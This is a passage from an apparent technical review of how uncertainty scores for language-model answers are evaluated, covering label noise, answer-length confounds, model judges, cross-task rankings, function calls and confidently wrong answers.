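If a and b are both 90%, the factor is 0.8, so a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and 0.70 becomes 0.66. The same factor applies to every score, so their order stays the same as long as a + b exceeds 1, apart from chance variation in a limited sample. Santilli and colleagues call AUROC "noisy but *unbiased*" in this case, which is true of the ranking, but their own derivation shows that the values move towards 0.5. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) reaches the equivalent result, with a factor of 1 − 2p, for labels that each flip with probability p.

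The ranking of the scores can be wrong if the label errors and a score have a common cause. Suppose there are 200 answers, 100 right and 100 wrong, and half of each group are long, so length is unrelated to correctness. One score flags every long answer. A better score flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, whatever their length. Two labelling rules each mark 50 right answers as wrong. The first rule picks them at random, and the second picks the 50 long right answers.

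| Labels | AUROC of the length score | AUROC of the better score |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 50 right answers mislabelled at random | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| The 50 long right answers mislabelled | 0.83 | 0.70 |

The two rules make the same number of errors, but only the second ranks the useless score first. Under the second rule, every answer labelled right is short, while 100 of the 150 labelled wrong are long. The length score therefore appears to find errors, but it only finds the kind of answer that the rule tends to mark wrong. Conversely, if a rule wrongly accepted long answers, for example because they listed several guesses along with the correct one, a score that rises with length would look worse than it is.

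Tests of sequence probability could easily be distorted in this way, because each extra token lowers the probability and ROUGE-L also tends to fall as an answer gets longer. Santilli and colleagues tested eight scores with seven labelling methods, on four models and four question sets. Baselines that only counted tokens or characters competed well when the labels came from word overlap or from similarity between numerical representations of the texts, but came last when model judges supplied the labels.

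In the same study, four people also labelled each of 450 randomly chosen answers. The model judges agreed most closely with their labels, followed by one variant of ROUGE-L that counts only the share of the reference's words found in the answer, so extra words do not lower the score.

Length is the easiest common cause to see, but Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could have the same effect. Unfamiliar wording may raise a model's uncertainty and also reduce the answer's overlap with the reference. Probes carry a further risk because they learn from correctness labels. If the training labels mark long answers wrong too often, a probe can learn to recognise long answers, and this will raise its test score when the test labels come from the same rule.

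### Length as a real sign of error

Answer length does contain some information about errors. Even with judge labels, *The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers tended to be longer. The paper suggests that models add context to keep a false answer coherent and that one mistake leads to others. It also tested the average length of ten sampled answers as a score. With five example questions in the prompt, the score's mean AUROC over the three question sets was 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. Without the examples, the gap was wider, with 0.680 and 0.645 for average length and 0.760 and 0.712 for semantic entropy. The claim that length rivals more elaborate scores therefore depends heavily on the prompt, but a new score still needs to beat answer length to show that it adds much.

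Checking whether a score only reflects length is more important for reasoning models, because their intermediate steps can vary greatly in length. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) notes earlier evidence that the length of these steps is by itself a competitive confidence signal, and reports its own results with and without controls for length. One such control, which the paper describes but attributes to other work, recomputes the measures separately among answers of similar length. If a score has an AUROC of 0.75 overall but 0.55 within each group, most of its success comes from length.

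Researchers can also remove the effect of length from the score. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) fits a straight line that predicts the score from the number of tokens, then subtracts the prediction from the score. If the line predicts an uncertainty of 0.4 for a ten-token answer and 0.7 for a thirty-token answer, a score of 0.6 becomes +0.2 for the shorter answer and −0.1 for the longer one. But this adjustment can discard useful information when long answers are in fact wrong more often.

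Whether to correct a score for answer length depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to find errors can use length as a clue, provided it is also related to errors on their own questions. A researcher who claims to have measured a model's uncertainty has to show that the score adds information beyond length. In both cases, the labels must not mark correct answers wrong because they are long, or the test will count the score as detecting errors that the model did not make.

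### Choosing a rule that favours a score

Researchers can improve a score's test results by choosing a favourable labelling rule, without improving the score itself. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared 14 scores and simple baselines on several question sets and counted how often each ranked in the top three, using labels from many model judges as the reference. They then searched for the labelling rule and settings that made each score look best.

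| Score | Share of tests in the top three, reference labels | Same, with the most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest log-probability of any token | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, adjusted for length | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| TokenSAR | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Picking the best of many noisy results inevitably produces some gain, and the experiment is not evidence that anyone has done this on purpose. But a researcher who tries several thresholds and reports the one with the most favorable result could get a similar gain unintentionally. Published thresholds for ROUGE-type rules range from 0.1 to 1, and Santilli and colleagues found that the best threshold varied between question sets. A poorly chosen threshold can give nearly every answer the same label.

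Software defaults can cause the same trouble. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard implementation of ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, returns zero if the answer or the reference has only one word. BLEU, a scoring rule from machine translation, returns zero for texts shorter than four words. Most reference answers in their question sets had one or two words, so these programs could mark a perfect match as wrong.

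### Do model judges solve the problem?

Model judges are clearly better than the usual overlap rules at grading short factual answers. A judge can recognise that "1813" and a sentence containing 1813 give the same date. Judges have also agreed closely with people in some checks. In *HALP* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026), a manual check of 100 outputs found one judge error, on a long paraphrase.

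High average agreement doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, however, because the few remaining errors may all favour the same score. Ilia and Aziz tested this directly. They had people label the answers of four small models to 300 questions and used those labels to rank seven uncertainty scores for each combination of model and question type. They then repeated the ranking with automatic labels, from exact matching to GPT-5.4-mini, and sorted the labelling methods by how well they matched the people. (The measure was F1, which combines the share of a method's positive labels that are correct with the share of true positives it finds.)

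The best group of methods, those with an F1 above 0.7, gave the score that should have been first an average rank between 1.0 and 2.3 across the combinations. The middle group, with an F1 from 0.3 to 0.7, gave it an average rank between 1.4 and 6.0. The best methods therefore usually kept the best score near the top but did not always put it first. The score that should have been fourth moved more, with average ranks between 2.5 and 6.7 even in the best group. Each combination had only 100 questions, so a few changed labels could reorder scores with similar AUROCs. The best group also included some overlap rules with well-chosen thresholds, so these figures do not describe language-model judges alone.

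Ilia and Aziz also found that label errors did the most harm to the most informative scores. Random errors can explain part of this. If they multiply each AUROC's distance from 0.5 by 0.8, as above, an AUROC of 0.90 falls by 0.08 and one of 0.60 falls by 0.02. But shrinking every distance by the same factor would not move the best score down to sixth place. That would require errors related to the scores, or a sample small enough for chance to reorder them.

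The choice of judge matters most when a score relies on a language model. If the same model computes P(True) and judges the answers, it may accept the same wrong answer in both roles, which makes the score look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues warn of this risk, though they expect it to be limited where judges make few errors. They also suspect that writing style could influence both a judge and a model's stated confidence. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-32B to label its training examples and Llama-3.1-70B to label its test examples. This prevents a trained score from doing better on the test by learning one judge's biases, although the two judges may share some of them.

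Most judges only decide whether an answer matches the reference. Santilli and colleagues gave their human annotators the same task and told them to ignore their own knowledge, so a false reference would mislead both. Two people don't always agree either. In the study by Ilia and Aziz, pairs of annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 on trivia and 0.75 on ambiguous questions, some of which have several valid answers. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect.)

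Test results also depend on what counts as an error. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal such as "I don't have enough information" as a hallucination. Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when the prompt included example questions. A high score on one of these refusals counts in the scoring method's favor, although the refusal contains no false claim to warn a user about.

### Several judges, or none

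A judge's verdict can change with the prompt or between runs of the same prompt. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a measured AUROC could reach 0.04. In *The Illusion of Progress*, which used one judge, the AUROCs of semantic entropy and average answer length for Mistral differed by 0.019, about half that amount. Two scores tested on the same labels partly share this variation, so their difference varies less than either AUROC alone, but a gap this small is still weak evidence that one score is better.

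Their remedy is to label the answers with several judge models and prompts, compute an AUROC from each set of labels, and average the results. Using four judges roughly halves the standard deviation, and using more than about ten adds little. All the judging for their experiments cost around $40, so expense doesn't justify relying on a single judge. Averaging reduces random variation and the effect of individual judges' peculiarities, but it can't remove a bias that all the judges share, which only a comparison with human labels would reveal.

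Some tasks need no judge because software can check the output, either by running a program's tests or by checking whether a text obeys a rule about its form. Ielanskyi and colleagues used both kinds of task and also had model judges assess the rule-bound texts. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, produced a ranking of the uncertainty scores at all similar to the exact check's. A judge told to look for the same meaning as the reference will reject a text that obeys the rule but has nothing in common with the reference.

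They also tested whether scores rise when the supplied text doesn't contain the answer to a question, or when its words are shuffled. These tests need no correctness labels, but a score that reacts to scrambled text may still miss a false answer to a clear question. To combine the results, they used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. The score with the higher AUROC in a test wins a game, and a 400-point rating lead means odds of about ten to one that it will win the next. The ratings differed between kinds of test. Adjusting scores for length helped on shuffled texts but hurt in practically every other setting, so a developer who chose a score by the shuffled-text test alone could end up with a worse detector of wrong answers.

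## How well do the scores detect hallucinations?

Agnimo and colleagues computed 46 uncertainty scores for three models on four tasks, each with its own definition of a hallucination. They used the same models and software throughout, so the results show whether a score that detects one kind of error also detects another.

### Four tasks, three old models

The answers for one task come from RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked every stretch of text that contradicts the supplied source or is unsupported by it. The other three tasks come from HalluLens, a benchmark that uses Wikipedia to represent what a model should have learned in training. Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, labelled the answers for those three tasks. Each model gave roughly 2,000 answers per task.

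| Task | What the model does | What counts as an error | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied text (RAGTruth) | Summarises a text, answers from a passage or turns data into prose | At least one stretch marked as contradicted or unsupported | 57–67% |
| Short answers (PreciseWikiQA) | Answers a factual question from memory | The answer doesn't match the reference | 86–93% |
| Long answers (LongWiki) | Writes several paragraphs from memory | Too few supported claims, or too many unsupported ones | 74–89% |
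| Invented entities (NonExistentRefusal) | Answers a question about something that doesn't exist | The answer accepts that it exists | 83–96% |

In the long-answer task, an entirely accurate answer can be labelled an error because it makes too few claims. Software splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. It then takes the harmonic mean of the share of claims that are supported and the number of supported claims divided by 32 (capped at 1). An answer that scores below 0.5 counts as an error. An answer with ten true claims and no false ones scores 0.476, so it falls below the threshold.

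All three models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B) date from 2023. Agnimo and colleagues chose them because RAGTruth has human labels for the answers of only six models, and these three are the small ones with open weights. The models got most of the questions wrong, which is very different from what someone asking a 2026 model everyday questions would see. AUROC doesn't depend directly on the error rate, but a strong model's rare mistakes may be harder or easier to detect than a weak model's frequent ones.

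The table gives the mean AUROC over the three models for nine of the scores and baselines. AttentionScore, which is new here, sums a quantity based on the model's attention weights over the tokens. These weights determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones.

| Score | Supplied text | Short answers | Long answers | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
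| Sequence probability | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Degree score (entailment) | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| AttentionScore | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| P(True) | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

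### Answers from memory

Most scores are informative on short answers. The degree score and semantic density have the highest mean, 0.75. Semantic density is a graded measure, related to semantic entropy, of how close the samples are to the answer being tested. In selective prediction, it achieved 45% of the improvement that a perfect ranking would bring over withholding answers at random. AlignScore, a trained model that compares an answer with a reference text, reached 0.90 when given the reference answer, so results well above 0.75 are possible with these labels.

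Semantic entropy scored 0.74 for Mistral-7B and 0.59 for Llama-2-13B, below the 0.79 it averaged in the 2024 test by Farquhar and colleagues. The two tests used different questions, models and entailment software, so the drop has no single explanation. Counting the distinct meanings among the ten samples worked better, at 0.73. P(True) did no better than chance, although Farquhar and colleagues had measured about 0.70 with a prompt that included worked examples.

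On long answers, the best scores were graph measures of contradictions between samples, and they reached only 0.65. Some of the results depend heavily on the threshold for counting an answer as right. When Agnimo and colleagues raised it from 0.5 to 0.7, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.58 to 0.68 for Llama-2-13B and fell from 0.53 to 0.42 for Mistral-7B. At the higher threshold only 26 and 30 answers counted as right, so chance may account for much of these changes.

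The results for invented entities look better than they are. For Llama-2-13B, AttentionScore and answer length both reached 0.87. Sequence probability reached 0.76, but perplexity fell to 0.25. Perplexity differs from sequence probability only in correcting for length, so the model's refusals must have been short, and its tokens must on average have been more probable when it described something nonexistent than when it declined to answer. Sequence probability worked because the made-up answers were long. The right answer on this task is always a refusal, which a reader can recognize without any score.

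### Answers that should follow a supplied text

On RAGTruth, most of the scores were close to chance and several fell below it, although the model was given a document containing the facts. Even AlignScore reached only 0.71.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.42, which means it tended to be higher for faithful answers than for unfaithful ones. The way it handles long texts may explain this. Two faithful summaries of an article can pick different details, so that neither entails the other, and each of the ten samples may then form its own group. In that case, the entropy depends only on how evenly the samples share the total probability. Two short answers with probabilities of 2% and 1% split it 67 to 33. But the probabilities of two 200-token texts can easily differ by a factor of 20,000, and then one text takes nearly all of the total and the entropy is close to zero. Long answers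 would then look more certain than short ones, although in RAGTruth they contain more hallucinations. This is a conjecture, but it is consistent with the AUROC of 0.48 for the number of distinct meanings, which would be near chance if nearly every sample counted as a separate meaning.

Sampling can also fail when the answers are short. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) tested six open models from 2024 with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters. Semantic entropy was the best score when the models had to answer from memory, but it did poorly when the supplied passage contradicted itself, contradicted common knowledge or did not contain the answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on self-contradictory passages, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.47 and perplexity 0.50. If a model picks the same one of two conflicting statements every time, its ten samples agree and semantic entropy is low.

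On the same passages, a score called RAUQ reached 0.71. It combines each token's probability with the attention the model pays to the token before it, because earlier work had found that this attention drops when an answer goes wrong. A variant that uses attention to the supplied text reached 0.72. These figures are probably optimistic, because Hajji and colleagues tuned both versions on their test benchmarks and took most of their correctness labels from AlignScore. In Agnimo and colleagues' RAGTruth test, RAUQ averaged only 0.44, so its success with contradictory passages doesn't extend to the ordinary summaries and reports in that dataset, at least for the older models.

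Hajji and colleagues also computed a single AUROC across all their datasets combined, which was 0.75 to 0.80 for semantic entropy, depending on the model. A combined figure can hide a failure such as the 0.47. If a score is high for every question in a hard dataset and low for every question in an easy one, it separates many wrong answers from right ones overall, even though it can't tell them apart within either dataset. A company whose chatbot only answers from its own manuals needs the AUROC for that task alone.

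### Length again, with human labels

For Llama-2-13B on RAGTruth, the number of tokens in the answer detected hallucinations better than every uncertainty score, with an AUROC of 0.75. AttentionScore came next with 0.69. The overlap rules discussed in the previous section cannot explain this result, because people labelled these answers.

Long answers offer more opportunities for error. In the shortest fifth of Llama-2-13B's answers, 27% contained a hallucination, compared with 85% in the longest fifth. If every sentence had an independent 10% chance of including an unsupported detail, a three-sentence answer would have a 27% chance of containing at least one, and an eighteen-sentence answer would have an 85% chance, even though its sentences were just as reliable.

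Agnimo and colleagues therefore recomputed the AUROCs within each fifth of the answers by length. The AUROC for length itself fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. Sequence probability and claim-conditioned probability stayed between 0.64 and 0.75 for Mistral-7B, so they carry information beyond length for that model. They dropped to around chance or below for both Llama models. AttentionScore's AUROC rose from 0.50 among the shortest answers to 0.77 among the longest for Llama-2-13B, but showed no such trend for Mistral-7B.

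The errors are also often small, which makes them harder to detect. In more than half of each model's faulty answers, the marked errors covered less than a tenth of the tokens. A single score for the whole answer has to reflect a wrong date or an invented detail among a few hundred acceptable words.

Detection also depended on the kind of error. With the best score for each model, chosen after the fact, the AUROC was 0.68 to 0.75 for statements that contradict the source and 0.58 to 0.68 for additions that the source doesn't support. Answers with both faults were easier to detect, at 0.69 to 0.77.

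### Does a good score stay good?

A developer who cannot test 46 scores will want to use the one that did best in a published comparison. Agnimo and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how risky this is. Tau compares two rankings pair by pair. It is 1 if the rankings order every pair the same way, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree on half.

With the model held fixed, the mean tau between the scores' rankings on different tasks was 0.09 to 0.13. Two scores ranked in a given order on short answers therefore have about a 55% chance of keeping that order on another task, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Rankings carried over better between models on the same task. Tau was 0.71 for long answers and 0.66 for short ones, so roughly 85% of pairs kept their order. For supplied texts and invented entities, tau was 0.34 and 0.30, so about two in three pairs did.

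The choice of judge mattered much less than the choice of task. When Qwen2.5-72B relabelled the HalluLens answers, the rankings of the scores hardly changed, although the two judges disagreed on 28% of Mistral-7B's long answers.

It was easier to predict which scores would perform poorly than which would perform well. Mahalanobis distance ranked among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated answer need not be unusual in the model's internal representations, since the model generates it in the same way as any other answer.

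Claim-conditioned probability was the most dependable of the scores, with means between 0.61 and 0.73 across the tasks, but it fell to about 0.5 for Llama-2-7B on supplied texts. It also ranked answers in much the same order as plain sequence probability, with a correlation of at least 0.78. So did CocoaMSP, which multiplies the sequence-probability score by how much ten further samples differ in meaning. Claim-conditioned probability's second model and CocoaMSP's extra samples therefore change the order only moderately. Someone with access to token probabilities can reasonably start with sequence probability and add a second model or extra samples only if a test on their own task shows a gain.

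### Function calls

Language models increasingly take actions as well as write text. In function calling, the model receives a list of functions and writes a line of code that other software executes, for example to transfer 200 euros to a named account. A wrong payment may be impossible to reverse, whereas a reader can ignore a false sentence, so the system has to use the score to block a wrong call before it runs.

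*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 requests. Some requests required one function call and others several, and some came with functions that the model didn't need. Software compared the structure of each call with a reference, so the labels didn't depend on wording or on a model's judgement. The researchers excluded the roughly 3% of calls that were not valid code, because these would never run.

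Sequence probability had a mean AUROC of 0.76 on all requests together, compared with 0.72 for semantic entropy, 0.68 for P(True) and 0.61 for the length of the call. The gap between the first two is small, given a typical standard error of about 0.025 for a single model, but sequence probability was ahead in all ten sets of requests. In two of these sets, Ye and colleagues added requests that no available function could fulfil and kept the cases in which the model made a call anyway. Sequence probability also detected these unwarranted calls, with an AUROC of 0.78 on the largest set.

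The strict format of function calls explains why sampling helps so little. The average token had a probability of 0.97, compared with 0.71 when the same models answered questions in ordinary language, and ten samples contained 3.4 distinct meanings on average instead of 6.4. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B added the argument "year=1882" to a search for a sculpture, although the correct call didn't contain it. All ten samples repeated the mistake, so semantic entropy registered nothing. The token "year" did have a slightly lower probability than its neighbours, and sequence probability picked that up. (The next section deals with wrong answers that leave no such trace.)

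Two adjustments brought small gains. Grouping calls by their structure, so that the order of the arguments doesn't matter, raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.72 to 0.74. Leaving out tokens that the syntax dictates, such as equals signs, raised the AUROC of sequence probability from 0.76 to 0.78, but a significance test across the models showed no systematic advantage. The second adjustment improved calibration more, reducing the error of sequence probability from 0.147 to 0.091 on a smoothed version of ECE. Before the change, sequence probability was mostly too low because it multiplies many probabilities slightly below 1. The average probability per token tended to be too high and was the worst calibrated of the scores.

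Ye and colleagues also found that if the software withholds the 30% of calls with the highest uncertainty, accuracy among the rest rises from just under 92% to 96% on the simplest requests. Out of 1,000 calls, about 28 wrong ones run instead of more than 80, but 300 calls wait for a person, and about 250 of those are correct. On the hardest requests, which combine several calls with unneeded functions, accuracy rises from 79% to 86%. One in seven of the calls that still run is therefore wrong, which might be acceptable for looking up train times but not for payments.

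### What an AUROC of 0.75 lets through

None of these three tests focuses on clinical or legal questions, uses a model with more than 13 billion parameters, or includes patients, doctors or lawyers working with the scores. Since rankings carry over so poorly between tasks, a hospital can't choose a score from a test on Wikipedia questions. It would have to run its own test, with labels from its own clinicians. Suppose the best score in that test has an AUROC of 0.75, about what the best ones reached above on short answers and function calls.

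If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, that figure means that the score ranks, on average, about 237 of the 950 correct answers above each wrong one. A clinician who reads from the top of the list will therefore read many correct answers before reaching a typical error. The figure doesn't mean that the score catches 75% of the errors.

To find out how many errors a threshold lets through, the hospital needs to know how the scores are distributed. A common simplification assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres lie d standard deviations apart. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution,

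AUROC = Φ(d/√2), and share of wrong answers caught = Φ(d + Φ⁻¹(f)),

where f is the share of right answers flagged by mistake. An AUROC of 0.75 gives d = 0.95, and the thresholds then work out as follows.

| Right answers flagged by mistake | Wrong answers caught | Wrong among the unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| 48 of 950 (5%) | 12 of 50 | 38 of 940 (4.0%) |
| 190 of 950 (20%) | 27 of 50 | 23 of 783 (2.9%) |
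| 433 of 950 (46%) | 40 of 50 | 10 of 527 (1.9%) |
| 748 of 950 (79%) | 48 of 50 | 2 of 204 (1.0%) |

If the hospital accepts false alarms on a fifth of the correct answers, it misses nearly half of the errors. To catch 48 of the 50 errors, it has to flag four fifths of all answers. The detector in the first section, which caught 80% of the errors and flagged 20% of the correct answers, would have an AUROC of about 0.88 under the same assumption.

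Real scores may not follow bell curves, in which case these figures don't hold. Suppose one score ranks 25 of the 50 errors above every correct answer and scatters the other 25 at random among the correct ones. Its AUROC is 0.75. Flagging the top 25 answers catches half of the errors with no false alarms, but the score doesn't help find the other 25 among the 975 unflagged answers. Suppose another score ranks 475 correct answers below every error and mixes the other 475 with the errors at random. Its AUROC is also 0.75. This score can't single out any error, but the clinicians can skip the 475 lowest-ranked answers, almost half of the reading, and still find all 50 errors.

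## Why do the scores miss confident errors?

A confident error is a wrong answer with a low uncertainty score, so a detector leaves it among the answers that nobody checks.

One cause is a falsehood that the model learned in training. If it wrongly learned that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, sequence probability and semantic entropy may both indicate confidence. Both calculations would be correct, because the model does give that answer nearly all the probability.

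A prompt can also cause a model to get a fact wrong even though it can recall it. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B for the national animal of Greenland, and it correctly answered "polar bear". With a different preamble that told it to be truthful and accurate, it answered "Arctic fox". Token probabilities depend on the whole prompt, so even a sentence unrelated to Greenland can shift probability from one animal to the other. Sampling ten answers won't reveal the shift, because every sample starts from the same prompt.

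Rewording the question may be enough to correct an error caused by the prompt, but correcting a falsehood the model has learned requires outside information.

### Certain errors on questions the model can answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors that a model makes with high certainty even though it can answer the question correctly. They collected six short answers to each question, one by always picking the most probable token and five by sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The follow-up, *HACK*, counts a question as known only if all six answers exactly match the reference. Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters met that standard on about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and a third of those in Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. Very few questions got a mix of right and wrong answers.

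The researchers then asked the same models the known questions with a new preamble. In one preamble, a child asks for help with a school project. Another, written with deliberate spelling mistakes, describes two students, Alice and Bob, who need only half marks to pass a test. *HACK* added preambles containing only a request for accuracy and 56 that resemble ordinary requests. The models now got 4–6% of the known TriviaQA questions and 7–14% of the known Natural Questions wrong, depending on the model and preamble. The ordinary requests caused almost as many errors as the story about Alice and Bob.

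Simhi and colleagues used three measures to decide which of these errors were certain: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that minimized the total number of certain wrong answers and uncertain right ones in a sample with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. By these measures, between 10% and 40% of the errors were certain. *HACK* found 9–43% with its ordinary requests. On Natural Questions, Mistral-7B answered roughly 9% of known questions incorrectly, and 40% of those errors had a high first-token probability, or about 36 certain errors per 1,000 known questions. The same calculation for TriviaQA gives about 9 per 1,000.

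Right and wrong answers overlap on any imperfect score, so some errors will always fall on the confident side of a threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption from the previous section, a score with an AUROC of 0.75 leaves 32% of errors there even at the best threshold, which is well within the range both papers report. The papers' percentages therefore don't show that confident errors are a special kind of error.

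Simhi and colleagues have better evidence that confident errors aren't random noise. They compared the questions that produced confident errors under different preambles, using Jaccard similarity (the number of items two sets share divided by the number in at least one of them). For Mistral on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the average similarity was 0.41, compared with 0.14 for random sets of errors of the same size. So the same questions tend to produce confident errors under different preambles. This rules out chance fluctuations in the score as the explanation, but confident and uncertain errors could still share a single mechanism.

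Six right answers may not show that a model "knows" something. *HACK* tested this by steering, or shifting the model's internal activations towards the average pattern for right answers. Steering supplies no facts about the question, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. It corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5–7% of those on questions that the model had failed six times out of six. The labels therefore reflect a real difference, although steering left most errors of both kinds uncorrected.

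### Asking the question again in other words

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) sort errors by a re-elicitation test. They repeat each question a model gets wrong in up to 30 paraphrases that add no hints, with several instructions and five settings for choosing tokens. The table gives their three classes of error and the share of wrong answers in each. The last column shows the results when they also instructed the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain.

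| Class | What the model does when asked again | Share | Share with "I don't know" invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | Gives the right answer at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Confabulation | Is always wrong and never expresses doubt | 36% | 4% |
| Expressed uncertainty | Is never right and expresses doubt at least once | 2% | 32% |

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. The errors in *HACK* on questions whose answers the models know would also count as semantic illusions, because the models answer correctly under another prompt.

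Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in almost the opposite sense from Farquhar and colleagues. If a model alternates between G12C and G12D, Farquhar and colleagues would call this confabulation because the answers are arbitrary, but Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion because one of the answers, G12C, is right.

The test for knowledge is lenient. A model has up to 450 chances (30 paraphrases, three instructions and five settings) and needs only one right answer, whereas *HACK* requires six out of six. For half of its semantic illusions, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on no more than 13% of paraphrases. The equivalent figure for Gemma 3 12B was 17%, so many semantic illusions may be facts that the model has barely learned. Testing more paraphrases can relabel a confabulation as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat the share of confabulations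 as an upper limit. They found that the labels changed little after about ten paraphrases.

They then re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on the same two models, with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The methods saw only the original question. Seven of them detect errors from signs of uncertainty, with these average results:

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
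|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Errors missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Mean score, "I don't know" invited | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, "I don't know" invited | 50% | 36% | 31% |

The detectors gave higher scores to expressed uncertainty than to either kind of hallucination. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure, because a reader needs no detector to notice "I'm not sure". But they label whole questions, not single answers. If a model states a falsehood without hedging when first asked, then says "I don't know" to one paraphrase, the question counts as expressed uncertainty, even though a detector that flags the falsehood has done something useful. The figures do support the conclusion that detectors work best on answers the model would take back if invited to. The detectors missed half of the few confabulations that the model did not take back when invited.

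The seven methods also varied widely around that 50% average, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. A miss rate alone doesn't show how well a detector separates right answers from wrong ones, since a detector that flags every answer misses no errors.

Kim and colleagues also give "confident" a special meaning. They call an answer confident if its wording expresses no doubt, whatever its uncertainty score. A model can say "The answer is G12D" without hedging and name a different protein in the next sample. Half of the remaining confabulations triggered a detector, so their uncertainty scores were not low even though their wording was confident.

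The two methods that use doubt expressed in words were the best uncertainty methods on expressed uncertainty and the worst on confabulations. The four that use internal activations were the best on confabulations, and they detected more of those than of the semantic illusions at every number of paraphrases from 1 to 30. This makes sense because a falsehood stated confidently contains no words of doubt, while the activations behind it may still differ from those behind a true answer. But the groups are very small, and one method belongs to both.

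Correcting an error was harder than detecting it. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that use outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations, which suggests that even these methods often fail to supply the missing fact.

### Agreement and truth

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) give the most general account of these failures in *Position*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They argue that the mainstream uncertainty scores for language models are "just unsupervised clustering". A clustering algorithm groups items by similarity, without labels. It can measure how tight the groups are and how far apart they lie, but not whether a group is correct. In the slides for their talk, they give the example of a model that is asked three times for the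 capital of Australia and answers "Sydney" each time. The answers form one tight group even though they are all wrong, since the capital is Canberra.

The description applies literally to semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning. It also fits the graph measures, because they estimate the number of meanings from eigenvalues that spectral clustering, a standard method, also uses to find groups.

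Chen and colleagues exempt token entropy and perplexity, ensembles of separately trained models, and probes trained on correctness labels. They set the token-based scores aside because these have performed poorly on free-form text. But Ye and colleagues found that sequence probability outperformed semantic entropy on function calls, so poor results on free-form text are not enough reason to exclude these scores. Excluding them also understates the problem, because token probability involves no clustering and yet is as high for a falsehood the model has learned well as for a truth.

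As evidence that the scores are unreliable, the paper compares the 10% of questions that each score ranks as most uncertain. It computes the Jaccard similarity of these sets for Qwen2.5-32B on QASC, a set of school science questions.

| Pair of scores | Jaccard similarity, top 10% | Share of questions in common |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy and P(True) | 0.08 | 15% |
| Semantic entropy and number of meanings | 0.13 | 24% |
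| Number of meanings and P(True) | 0.22 | 37% |

The last column converts the similarity J to 2J/(1 + J), the share of each set that also appears in the other. Two random selections would share 10%, so the overlap between semantic entropy and P(True) is barely above chance. A reviewer who checks the most uncertain tenth of answers will see very different answers depending on which score is used.

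But the low overlap between the scores doesn't fit well with the paper's main claim. If the scores all measured the same agreement within the model, they should pick out largely the same questions. The scores must be noisy or measure different things, and a test on one model and one dataset can't show which.

Chen and colleagues also object that the scores depend on settings such as the temperature, the number of samples and the threshold for calling two answers equivalent. As the temperature approaches zero, every sample becomes the same and semantic entropy can no longer detect anything. One defence is that these settings give engineers useful control. Chen and colleagues reply that an engineer may choose the decision threshold, and so how many answers to flag, but a sampling setting shouldn't drastically change how the scores rank the answers.

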